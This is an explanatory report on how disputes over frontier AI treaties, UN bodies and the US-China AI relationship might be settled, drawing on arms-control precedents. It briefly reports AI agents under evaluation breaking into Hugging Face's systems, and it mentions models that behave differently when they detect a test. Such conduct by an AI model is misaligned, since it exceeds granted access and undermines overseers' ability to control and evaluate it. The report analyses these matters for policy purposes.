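# How disputes between governments, companies and international bodies over advanced AI would be settled

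## What the disputes are about and who can be a party to them

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI. No single authority governs frontier AI. National governments regulate the companies on their territory, international bodies study and discuss the technology, and researchers have drafted treaties that would place parts of it under the joint control of several states. Any such arrangement gives more than one authority a say, and they will sometimes disagree. International law has long had procedures for disagreements between states, from private talks to binding judgments, and arms control treaties have added others, such as inspections on request.

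The word "dispute" has a narrower meaning in law than in ordinary use. In the Mavrommatis case of 1924, the Permanent Court of International Justice defined it as a disagreement on a point of law or fact, or a conflict of legal views or interests, between two persons. Its successor, the International Court of Justice, held in 1962 that one side must also positively oppose the other's claim. A dispute over AI therefore exists when one party makes a claim of fact, law or right and another rejects it. Two governments that distrust each other's laboratories do not have a dispute on that basis alone, but they would have one if the first accused the second of training a forbidden model and the second denied it.

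### Facts, meaning, policy and authority

A draft treaty shows most clearly what the disputes would be about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, holds that building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all tasks) with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. In November 2025 it published a model agreement to prevent that. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the limits are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. The draft requires monitoring of training runs above 10²² FLOP and forbids further training of an existing model ("post-training") above 10²³ FLOP and all training above 10²⁴. By 2025 about thirty models had already passed 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft's limit on all training.

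Some disputes are about facts. For example, one state might claim that a data centre in another state carried out a training run larger than the ban allows, and the other state might reply that the chips were used for weather forecasting. Chip records or an inspection could in principle settle the dispute, whatever either state thinks of the rule.

In a dispute over meaning, both sides agree about what happened but disagree about whether a rule covers it. The MIRI draft restricts research into training methods that would "significantly increase" a general-purpose system's capabilities towards superintelligence, but leaves narrow uses such as medical diagnosis unrestricted. The restriction might or might not cover a laboratory that invents a better training method while working on a medical model. States have already argued for years about the meaning of terms in talks on autonomous weapons.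 *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that in 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the working description of these weapons, while most other states wanted to delete it. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target, while most others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it. In November 2026 governments agreed in Geneva to start developing rules but left open whether the rules will be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

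Policy disputes are about what the rule should be. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, so a threshold for training computation that was cautious one year may be lax the next. One government may want to lower the threshold immediately, while another may see that as an attack on its industry. Test results alone can't settle the disagreement, because the choice also depends on how much risk each side will accept and what it would give up. The disagreement becomes a dispute in the strict sense when a government claims a right to have the threshold changed or to stop the change.

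Some disputes are about who has the authority to decide. When the United Nations was choosing a scientific panel on AI, a US official named Lovelace said, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. Lovelace also complained that the selection had not been transparent. UN Secretary-General António Guterres answered that the 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, which addresses the complaint about transparency but not the objection to international authority.

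Real disputes usually mix these kinds, and governments may have reasons to present one kind as another. Bruun and colleagues trace the seemingly technical argument over how to define weapons to states' concern about how many of their own systems a future agreement would cover. This matters for procedure because an inspector can establish whether a training run took place, but will be of little use if the accused government's real objection is that the threshold is too low.

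### States, regulators, companies and international bodies

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, a principle codified in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state that accepts a treaty's rules does not automatically accept a court's power to judge whether it has followed them. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between two states only if both have agreed to its jurisdiction, either in advance or for that particular case.

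Relying on consent is awkward for AI treaties of the MIRI type, which are based on the belief that one superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone. MIRI's draft does not bind non-parties, but it obliges its parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against them. As a last resort, it authorises cyber or military action against facilities that are developing superintelligence. A state that never signed could therefore be targeted under the agreement and have no right to use its dispute procedure.

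A country's regulators have no separate standing abroad. International law treats the acts of a ministry, an intelligence agency or a constituent state such as California as acts of the country, and a government cannot excuse breaking a treaty by citing its domestic law. If two American agencies interpret a treaty differently, the other parties can still hold the United States responsible.

Companies own the models and most of the evidence, but only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice. A company with a grievance against a foreign government must normally sue in that country's courts or persuade its own government to take up the claim. Its government may decline, or give up the claim in exchange for something else. The main exception is that many investment treaties let a foreign investor take the host state directly to arbitration, though the United States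 and China have no such treaty with each other. A company can challenge its own government in domestic courts, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. States apply treaty restrictions on training to companies through national law, so each state has to answer to the other parties to the treaty for what its companies do.

International bodies have few powers beyond those that states gave them in a founding document. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect because states have signed agreements that admit its inspectors. The UN General Assembly can create a panel or convene a meeting, but its resolutions on how states should act are generally recommendations.

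### The means listed in the UN Charter

Article 33 of the UN Charter lists the peaceful means by which states are to seek a solution to any dispute likely to endanger international peace and security. The first is negotiation, in which the parties talk and nothing is settled unless both agree. In an enquiry, a neutral body establishes the facts. A mediator carries proposals between the parties and may add some. Conciliation is more formal, with a commission that studies the whole dispute and recommends terms the parties may refuse. Arbitration and judicial settlement both end in a binding decision. The parties help choose the arbitrators, but judicial settlement takes place in a standing court whose judges they mostly do not choose. The article also lists regional organisations and any other peaceful means the parties prefer.

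Each step on the list, from negotiation to judgment, tends to take more control away from the disputants. States need not follow the steps in order, and they can stop partway. Different disputes also suit different methods. Enquiry is meant for disputed facts, while courts and arbitrators are best at deciding what a text means. A disagreement about where a threshold should lie gives judges little to apply unless the treaty contains a standard for setting it, so the parties will usually have to rely on negotiation or conciliation. Disputes over authority are the hardest to match to a method. A court can rule on its own jurisdiction, and the International Court of Justice has express power to do so, but a government that denies the court's right to hear the case may also deny its right to decide that question.

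### The main designs for joint oversight

The most familiar proposal is an "IAEA for AI", an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and two colleagues suggested an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The IAEA's history suggests that such an agency could be slow to gain strong powers. States founded the IAEA in 1957, but it obtained its strongest inspection powers, under the Additional Protocol, only from 1997.

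MIRI has published two draft agreements. The book draft is a treaty published online with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The report draft is the November 2025 agreement with the FLOP limits described above. It would begin as a deal between the United States and China, which other states would join later, and it would move every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) into monitored facilities. Under its article on disputes, a state has five days to respond to an inquiry, after which an executive council, initially made up of the same two countries, may act as neutral arbitrator.

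Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has explored an "Intelsat for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most mental work). Intelsat was a US-led consortium through which governments built a global satellite communications network from 1964, with votes weighted by investment. Under the AGI version, the participating countries would jointly own a developer, so many of their disputes would be between shareholders rather than rivals.

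Other proposed bodies would only advise or coordinate. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes, among other things, a commission to build expert consensus on opportunities and risks, and a separate organisation to set international safety standards and help states apply them. The standards organisation might also monitor compliance with a future regime.

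*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), the widest survey of such ideas, sorts forty-nine proposals into seven models by the function each institution would serve. The last column of the table is an inference from those functions and is not part of the survey's taxonomy.

| Model | Function | Existing example | Disputes it might narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establish shared knowledge of an issue | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Facts about the technology in general |
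| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Help states agree on a response | G7, G20 | Policy |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Align national rules and standards | International Civil Aviation Organization | Meaning |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevent dangerous production, spread or use | IAEA | Facts about a particular state |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Give warning and limit shocks | Financial Stability Board | Facts during an incident |
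| International joint research | Pursue a common project | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Policy among the project's members |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Share a technology with those who lack it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Policy on who gets access |

None of the seven models has the function of settling disputes. The closest are coordination, which can include monitoring compliance, and enforcement. Only two of the proposals, as Maas and Villalobos describe them, include a court or an arbitration board. Paul Nemitz proposes an AI treaty with institutions modeled on those of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, including an international court to enforce it. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez proposes an international secretariat that would issue "red notices" about dangerous systems, and an arbitration board. The board would hear complaints from member states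 and from developers contesting a notice, which would give companies a standing they ordinarily lack.

The gap results partly from sorting institutions by type. Almost any institution might need a way to settle disputes, so dispute settlement would not appear as a type of its own. Under the IAEA's statute, for example, unresolved disputes about the statute's interpretation go to the International Court of Justice. Even so, the literature contains far more ideas about what an AI agency should do than about what happens when a member says the agency is wrong.

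### What exists in December 2026

The United Nations has two bodies devoted to AI, and neither can settle a dispute. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 through a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. It assesses existing research in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups, lasting up to two days. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military matters, which excludes some of the disputes that governments would care about most.

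The panel released a preliminary report in July that ranged from the state of AI science to human rights and the economy (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). In September it published a brief on a single incident, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarised the panel's conclusion that stopping this incident did not ensure control over more capable agents. An expert body can evidently examine a particular incident quickly. But the panel's mandate is to synthesise research, and it has no right to enter a laboratory and no power to find that a state has broken a commitment.

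The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* points out that the Dialogue has no explicit institutional or legal authority to turn talk into action. The second meeting is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold consultations among governments to find common ground on priorities. Views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the first co-chairs' summary, quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

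China proposed a separate institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025. Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, outlines one possible form for it in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026): a treaty-based organisation for civil AI, with a framework convention first and more demanding protocols later. He expects it to provide "mechanisms for dispute resolution" but does not specify them. The design is his own and does not show what Beijing would accept. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) that China wants to build alternative institutions for AI governance. If it builds them, governments may have to argue about which organisation should handle a dispute before they can address the dispute itself.

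The United States has preferred a domestic agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, a much wider sense than MIRI's. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. No other government is a party to the accord, so none can invoke its commitments.

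### The distillation dispute

A 2026 dispute over distillation shows how a dispute proceeds when there is no agreed rule and no agreed place to take it. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since late 2024, using networks of proxies to get round geographic restrictions, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

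The legal claim is weaker than the language used to make it. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, and they specifically allege a breach of the American companies' terms of use. OpenAI's terms limit the use of its output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission, according to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). But terms of use are private contracts, and China is not a party to them. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property obliges its members to protect trade secrets, which might support a claim, but its text dates from 1994 and does not specifically address whether a chatbot's answers can be trade secrets.

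China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation on 9 September as groundless and without legal basis. Its spokesperson said distillation is a common and neutral technique that American firms also use, some of them on Chinese models, according to *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported that the ministry had made the same claim about American firms in July. The spokesperson offered "constructive and professional discussions" and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson was asked about the allegations the same day and said she had not read the reports, according to *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) by Global Times, another state outlet.

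This dispute involves all four kinds of disagreement. The two governments disagree about facts (the scale of the copying and whether Beijing knew), about whether such copying amounts to theft, and about whether anyone should restrict it. China also objects to the United States acting as accuser and judge, which is a disagreement about authority. The public evidence settles little of this. The published advisory lists the American models involved and the skills extracted, but outsiders cannot check the attribution without the companies' access logs. American officials call industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

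The governments had tried direct talks, the first step in settling a dispute. In Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, the Chinese side said it was open to acting where conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. The offer was hard to accept or refuse because the two sides had no shared definition of theft in this setting. Washington has since announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, but the channel is of limited use against a commercial practice that one side regards as normal.

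So each side has acted alone. The agencies advised American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence about them and subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence before Chinese companies can use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say the American companies' safeguards have helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model. They also say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

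## Consultation before accusation: commissions, clarification requests and hotlines

The Chengdu talks on distillation had neither an agreed rule nor a procedure. Arms control treaties usually provide both. A party that suspects a violation first asks the other party privately for an explanation. This is called consultation, which means talks about whether the parties are keeping to an existing agreement.

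Negotiation aims to change the terms or write new ones. It can run alongside consultation, because a party that finds a rule ambiguous while consulting may propose a clearer one. A hotline is for carrying urgent messages in a crisis. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct teletype link in June 1963, after their messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline doesn't oblige either side to explain its actions, or even to answer. In February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina.

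An AI hotline would suit a government that needs to warn another about an AI agent loose on foreign networks. But governments would need to consult each other to determine whether a company's training run last month exceeded a treaty limit.

### How a consultative commission works

The best-known consultative commission is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union created under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy, and the commission met in Geneva at least twice a year. Its task under Article XIII was to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". Sessions were private, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

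The two-member commission took no votes and had no power to issue rulings. If the delegations agreed on an explanation or a procedure, they could write it down. Otherwise the complaint stayed open, and either side could raise it again at the next session.

Privacy made it easier for a government to change its conduct without admitting a breach. In 1973 and 1974 the United States observed a Soviet air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles during tests, which the treaty might have forbidden. American officials raised the matter in early 1975. The Soviet side denied any breach, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. Soviet officials complained about the large covers American crews put over missile silos during construction, and the United States later made the covers smaller.

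The drawback is that outsiders can't tell whether an open complaint reflects cheating or a misunderstanding, and an accused government can talk for years with few consequences. Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, argued in 1985, pointing to one case in particular, that American concerns raised in the commission went unresolved.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 to 1989

In mid-1983 American satellites found a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because a radar deep inland could help guide a nationwide missile defence. This one stood some 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across about 4,000 kilometres of Soviet land.

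The United States raised the radar in the commission that autumn. The Soviet delegation answered that it was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty permitted anywhere. American officials replied that it closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars and pointed the wrong way for tracking satellites.

The positions barely moved for four years. President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and a year later that it certainly was. Moscow complained in turn about American radars in Greenland and England. In September 1987 the Soviet government let a group of US congressmen walk through the unfinished building, and the next month it halted construction. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Americans in September 1989 that the radar would come down. In October he admitted to the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature, that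 it had violated the treaty. Later Soviet accounts suggest that the government chose the site because one in the far north would have cost more.

The commission deserves only part of the credit. It gave both governments a place to argue while the treaty stayed in force, but the concession took six years and came through the foreign minister. By then the Soviet leader was Mikhail Gorbachev, who had inherited the project. The United States had also made clear that it would not conclude a new strategic weapons treaty while the radar stood.

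### The 9M729 missile, 2013 to 2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its consultative body, the Special Verification Commission, met when either party asked. The United States first raised its concern about a new Russian cruise missile in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. The commission, which had not met since 2003, discussed the matter in November 2016 and December 2017, but neither session settled the dispute.

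The two sides disagreed about whether the complaint was specific enough to answer. American officials say they gave Russia the names of the companies involved and the missile's test history, including coordinates. Russian officials said they had received only fragments and no proof. In late 2017 the United States publicly identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that a missile of that name existed but denied that it broke the treaty.

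The treaty let a party test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had first flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. By his account, each series of tests could pass as legal, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile of forbidden range.

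Russia said the 9M729 was an upgrade of a permitted missile, the 9M728, with a heavier warhead, better guidance and a maximum range of 480 kilometres. In January 2019 its defence ministry showed a launcher and a missile canister to journalists and foreign military attachés. The United States and its allies stayed away, arguing that displaying a canister could not show how far the missile inside could fly. Russia had its own complaints, mainly that American launchers at a missile-defence base in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, which the United States denied. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

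In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, told Reuters that Russia was firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian official said one missile had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that figure is right, it supports the American account, though it emerged six years too late for the commission to use.

### Why one complaint succeeded and the other failed

The radar's legality depended mainly on where it stood and which way it faced, and a satellite could photograph both. It also took years to build, so the complaint was still relevant despite slow talks. A short test flight does not reveal a missile's maximum range, which depends on its engine and fuel. The American case rested on intelligence that Washington was unwilling to publish, so Moscow could dismiss it. Neither commission could send inspectors, and the INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

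The politics also differed. Gorbachev wanted further arms agreements and could blame his predecessors for the radar. By 2018 the Russian government had complained for years that the INF Treaty bound Russia but not its neighbours, and the American government had a similar concern about China. With only two cases, nobody can say how much of the difference came from the evidence and how much from the politics.

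An AI treaty would produce complaints of both sorts. An undeclared data centre is a bit like the radar, because others may be able to see the building, cooling and power supply it needs. A forbidden training run inside a declared data centre is closer to the missile, because the building looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

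### Deadlines for an answer

Unlike the two commissions, the Chemical Weapons Convention sets a deadline for a satisfactory answer. Under Article IX, a party that receives a request for clarification must reply as soon as possible and within ten days. The reply must contain enough information to resolve the doubt and explain how it does so. A dissatisfied party can then take the request to the convention's executive council, which forwards it to the other state within 24 hours. That state has another ten days to reply.

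The procedure had a prominent test in October 2021, when 45 states sent Russia questions about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied in two days and sent its own questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The 45 states said the reply did not answer their questions. A government can evidently meet a deadline for replying without providing the information requested.

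Both MIRI drafts adapt and shorten this procedure. Article XI is worded almost identically in the report draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), and the book draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. A party with a concern notifies the party it suspects and sends a copy to the executive council and the director-general, who runs the technical staff. The suspected party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not resolve the issue, the first party may ask the council for help, which can include a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site).

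Copying in the council departs from the ABM model, in which a complaint could stay between the two governments indefinitely. But the drafts are weaker in one respect than the convention they borrow from. They require "clarification" but, unlike the convention, don't require enough information to answer the doubt, so a reply like Russia's in 2021 would arguably comply.

### A training run shorter than the deadline

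Scher and colleagues chose five days because AI moves faster than chemical weapons programmes, and they accept that the period may have to be shorter still. A calculation with the drafts' own numbers shows why. Both drafts ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The report draft rates an Nvidia H100 chip at 989 TFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations per second. That is a theoretical peak. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and 40% of the peak is a reasonable figure for a large, well-run job; Meta reported 38 to 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model. For 10,000 chips the time needed is

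10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 253,000 seconds ≈ 2.9 days.

A state could therefore receive a notice on the day a training run began, acknowledge it on time, and reach the treaty's training limit two days before its explanation was due. With twice as many chips, it would reach the limit in half the time.

| H100 chips, at 40% of peak | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 (the largest cluster the drafts leave unmonitored) | about 5 years |
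| 5,850 | 5 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days |
| 19,500 | 36 hours |
| 100,000 | 7 hours |

The last row is realistic, since xAI was running a cluster of about 100,000 H100s in 2024. The limit on further training of existing models is ten times lower, so 10,000 chips would reach it in about seven hours. The convention's ten-day period would be worse, because fewer than 3,000 chips could finish the larger run in that time. All these figures assume that the suspicion arises on the first day of the run. If it arises later, less of the run is left to stop.

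One reply is that other articles are supposed to prevent a training run from starting, and that Article XI was never meant to catch one in progress. Like the report draft, the book draft confines clusters larger than sixteen H100s to declared facilities, where an international agency monitors chip use continuously. Possible methods include in-person inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements. If the agency cannot get enough assurance, the chips must stay switched off. The report draft goes further for runs above 10²² FLOP, which may begin only after American and Chinese inspectors on site have approved them in writing.

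Under either draft, a state that wanted to carry out the 2.9-day run would have to hide 10,000 chips, 625 times the largest unmonitored cluster, or deceive the inspectors at a declared site. This is a good reply for ordinary commercial data centres, but a weaker one for military and intelligence facilities, where the drafts allow less intrusive monitoring so that governments will accept the agreement at all. Rivals would probably be most suspicious of those sites. Scher and colleagues also warn that remote monitoring with present technology probably has security holes, so they want inspectors on site until something better exists.

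The five-day deadline is therefore a backstop for cases in which monitoring has failed, which are also the cases where 2.9 days matters. A worried party can act faster under Article X, which lets it request a challenge inspection on credible information without first waiting for a clarification. If the council approves, the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours. But Article XI does not require the suspected state to stop anything while a question is pending. A duty to pause the suspected workload until the answer arrives would remove most of the benefit of stalling. It would also let any party interrupt a rival's lawful work by voicing a suspicion, so the drafters would need to limit how often a party could use it.

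Shortening the deadline also has a drawback, because an honest government may need several days to get records from a company, check them and remove military or commercial secrets. The drafters say they hope the process will be quick enough for parties to wait for its result before they resort to sabotage or force. They concede that no agreement can prevent a state from acting when it thinks its security requires it.

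### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have no agreement of this kind. What they have, since September 2026, is an arrangement to talk. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented it as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Four days later China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. (American and Chinese delegations had in fact met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under the previous US administration.)

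Both governments published the outcome in nearly the same wording at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". It also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), refers to an "AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents".

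Even these two short passages left room for different accounts. The White House said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text does not use the term. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (Guangming Online, 2026, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*), a commitment missing from his own government's list of eight outcomes. These differences don't matter much yet, but they show how quickly accounts diverge when officials summarise an agreement from memory or for effect.

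The texts do not define an incident, name the offices that would send and receive messages through the channel, or set a deadline for replies. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. For example, it is hard to say whether the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have qualified, since the agents were American but the consequences could have reached users anywhere. Crises between the armed forces may be handled separately, because the two militaries agreed to conclude their own memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

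The arrangement excludes export controls on AI chips and on the equipment for making them, according to the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Yet Stanciuc describes these controls as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests for the visit. Leaving them out probably made the channel easier to agree on. It also gives China less reason to value the channel, because China has to raise its main grievance about American AI policy elsewhere.

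The arrangement lacks the most basic element of a consultative commission, a set of commitments to consult about. Neither government has promised the other to limit training or to keep particular safeguards on its models, so neither can ask whether the other is complying. The channel resembles a hotline, and the dialogue is a forum that might one day negotiate an agreement.

Some specialists think governments should not attempt much more than this. At a Brookings Institution event in October, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting with "selective sharing". The two sides would discuss limited information about incidents, some of it already public, before trying to negotiate what each must disclose. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on topics such as how to test models that behave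 differently when they detect a test. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage, citing the two countries' different views of the risks and a lack of data.

Lewis's objection applies to the MIRI drafts, which assume that both governments already see superintelligence as a mortal danger. It is a weaker objection to consultation in general. The ABM commission worked between governments that disagreed about nearly everything else, but it had an agreed treaty text to work from.

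### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and accounts of what they agreed about AI differ. According to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a definition. In September he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Euronews' headline on the day of the meeting, however, was *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

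The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

In the Chinese account, Xinhua's Russian-language readout *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should increase contacts, prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The readout presents this as Xi's own call rather than as something the two sides agreed. The difference in wording is probably deliberate, because the readout does record an agreement elsewhere, on drawing up an action plan for relations. Xi's sentence also covers all AI, while Bessent's covers military decisions.

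Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes the understanding even more narrowly, as one about major strikes, and observes that neither side has explained how it would work. Suppose one country's navy lets an AI system fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an officer. That looks like a breach on Bessent's wording, but it is not one if the understanding covers only major strikes, or if Xi merely urged a principle on Trump, because then there is no commitment to break.

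This is not yet a dispute in the strict sense, but it would become one if Washington accused Beijing of breaking the agreement and Beijing replied that no agreement existed. The two governments avoided this problem in Lima in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put the sentence in their written accounts, so each could quote it to the other, although that pledge also had no verification behind it.

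## Establishing the facts: inspections, evidence and attribution

After consultation, two governments may still give different accounts of the same event. If they disagree about something physical, such as what a data centre was doing last week, inspectors can visit the site. Most of the detailed proposals for AI agreements provide for such visits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found challenge inspections in six.

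### Why a state may accept inspectors and refuse a judgment

*Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention assigns establishing the facts and judging the parties to different people. Inspectors visit a suspected site "for the sole purpose of determining facts". Their report covers what they found and how much access the host allowed. The executive council, made up of governments, then considers whether the host broke the convention and whether the accuser abused the right to request a visit.

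Not having to assign blame partly protects the inspectors. A chemist can identify a nerve agent without having an opinion on treaty law, and governments find the result harder to dismiss if the chemist doesn't also say who is guilty.

Separating fact-finding from judgment also lets a government accept the first without the second. A government that admits inspectors can concede that a training run took place and still argue that an exemption covered it. Accepting a judgment means letting others, perhaps including rivals, decide what the government was entitled to do. The Hague Convention of 1899, which provided for international commissions of inquiry, limited their reports to a statement of facts and left governments free to decide how to respond.

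Britain and Russia set up such a commission after Russian warships in the North Sea mistook British fishing boats for Japanese torpedo boats and fired on them in October 1904. The commission's five admirals found that no torpedo boats had been there. Both governments had also asked them to consider who was responsible, which went beyond fact-finding. They held the Russian commander responsible, and Russia paid compensation.

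Fact and judgment would be harder to separate for AI. Suppose inspectors find that a laboratory used 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model. Under both MIRI drafts, that is below the limit for training a new model but five times the limit for further training of an existing one. If the laboratory started from an old model and changed it heavily, the inspectors would have to decide whether the result counts as a new model, and their decision would largely determine whether the run was legal.

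### Who can stop a challenge inspection

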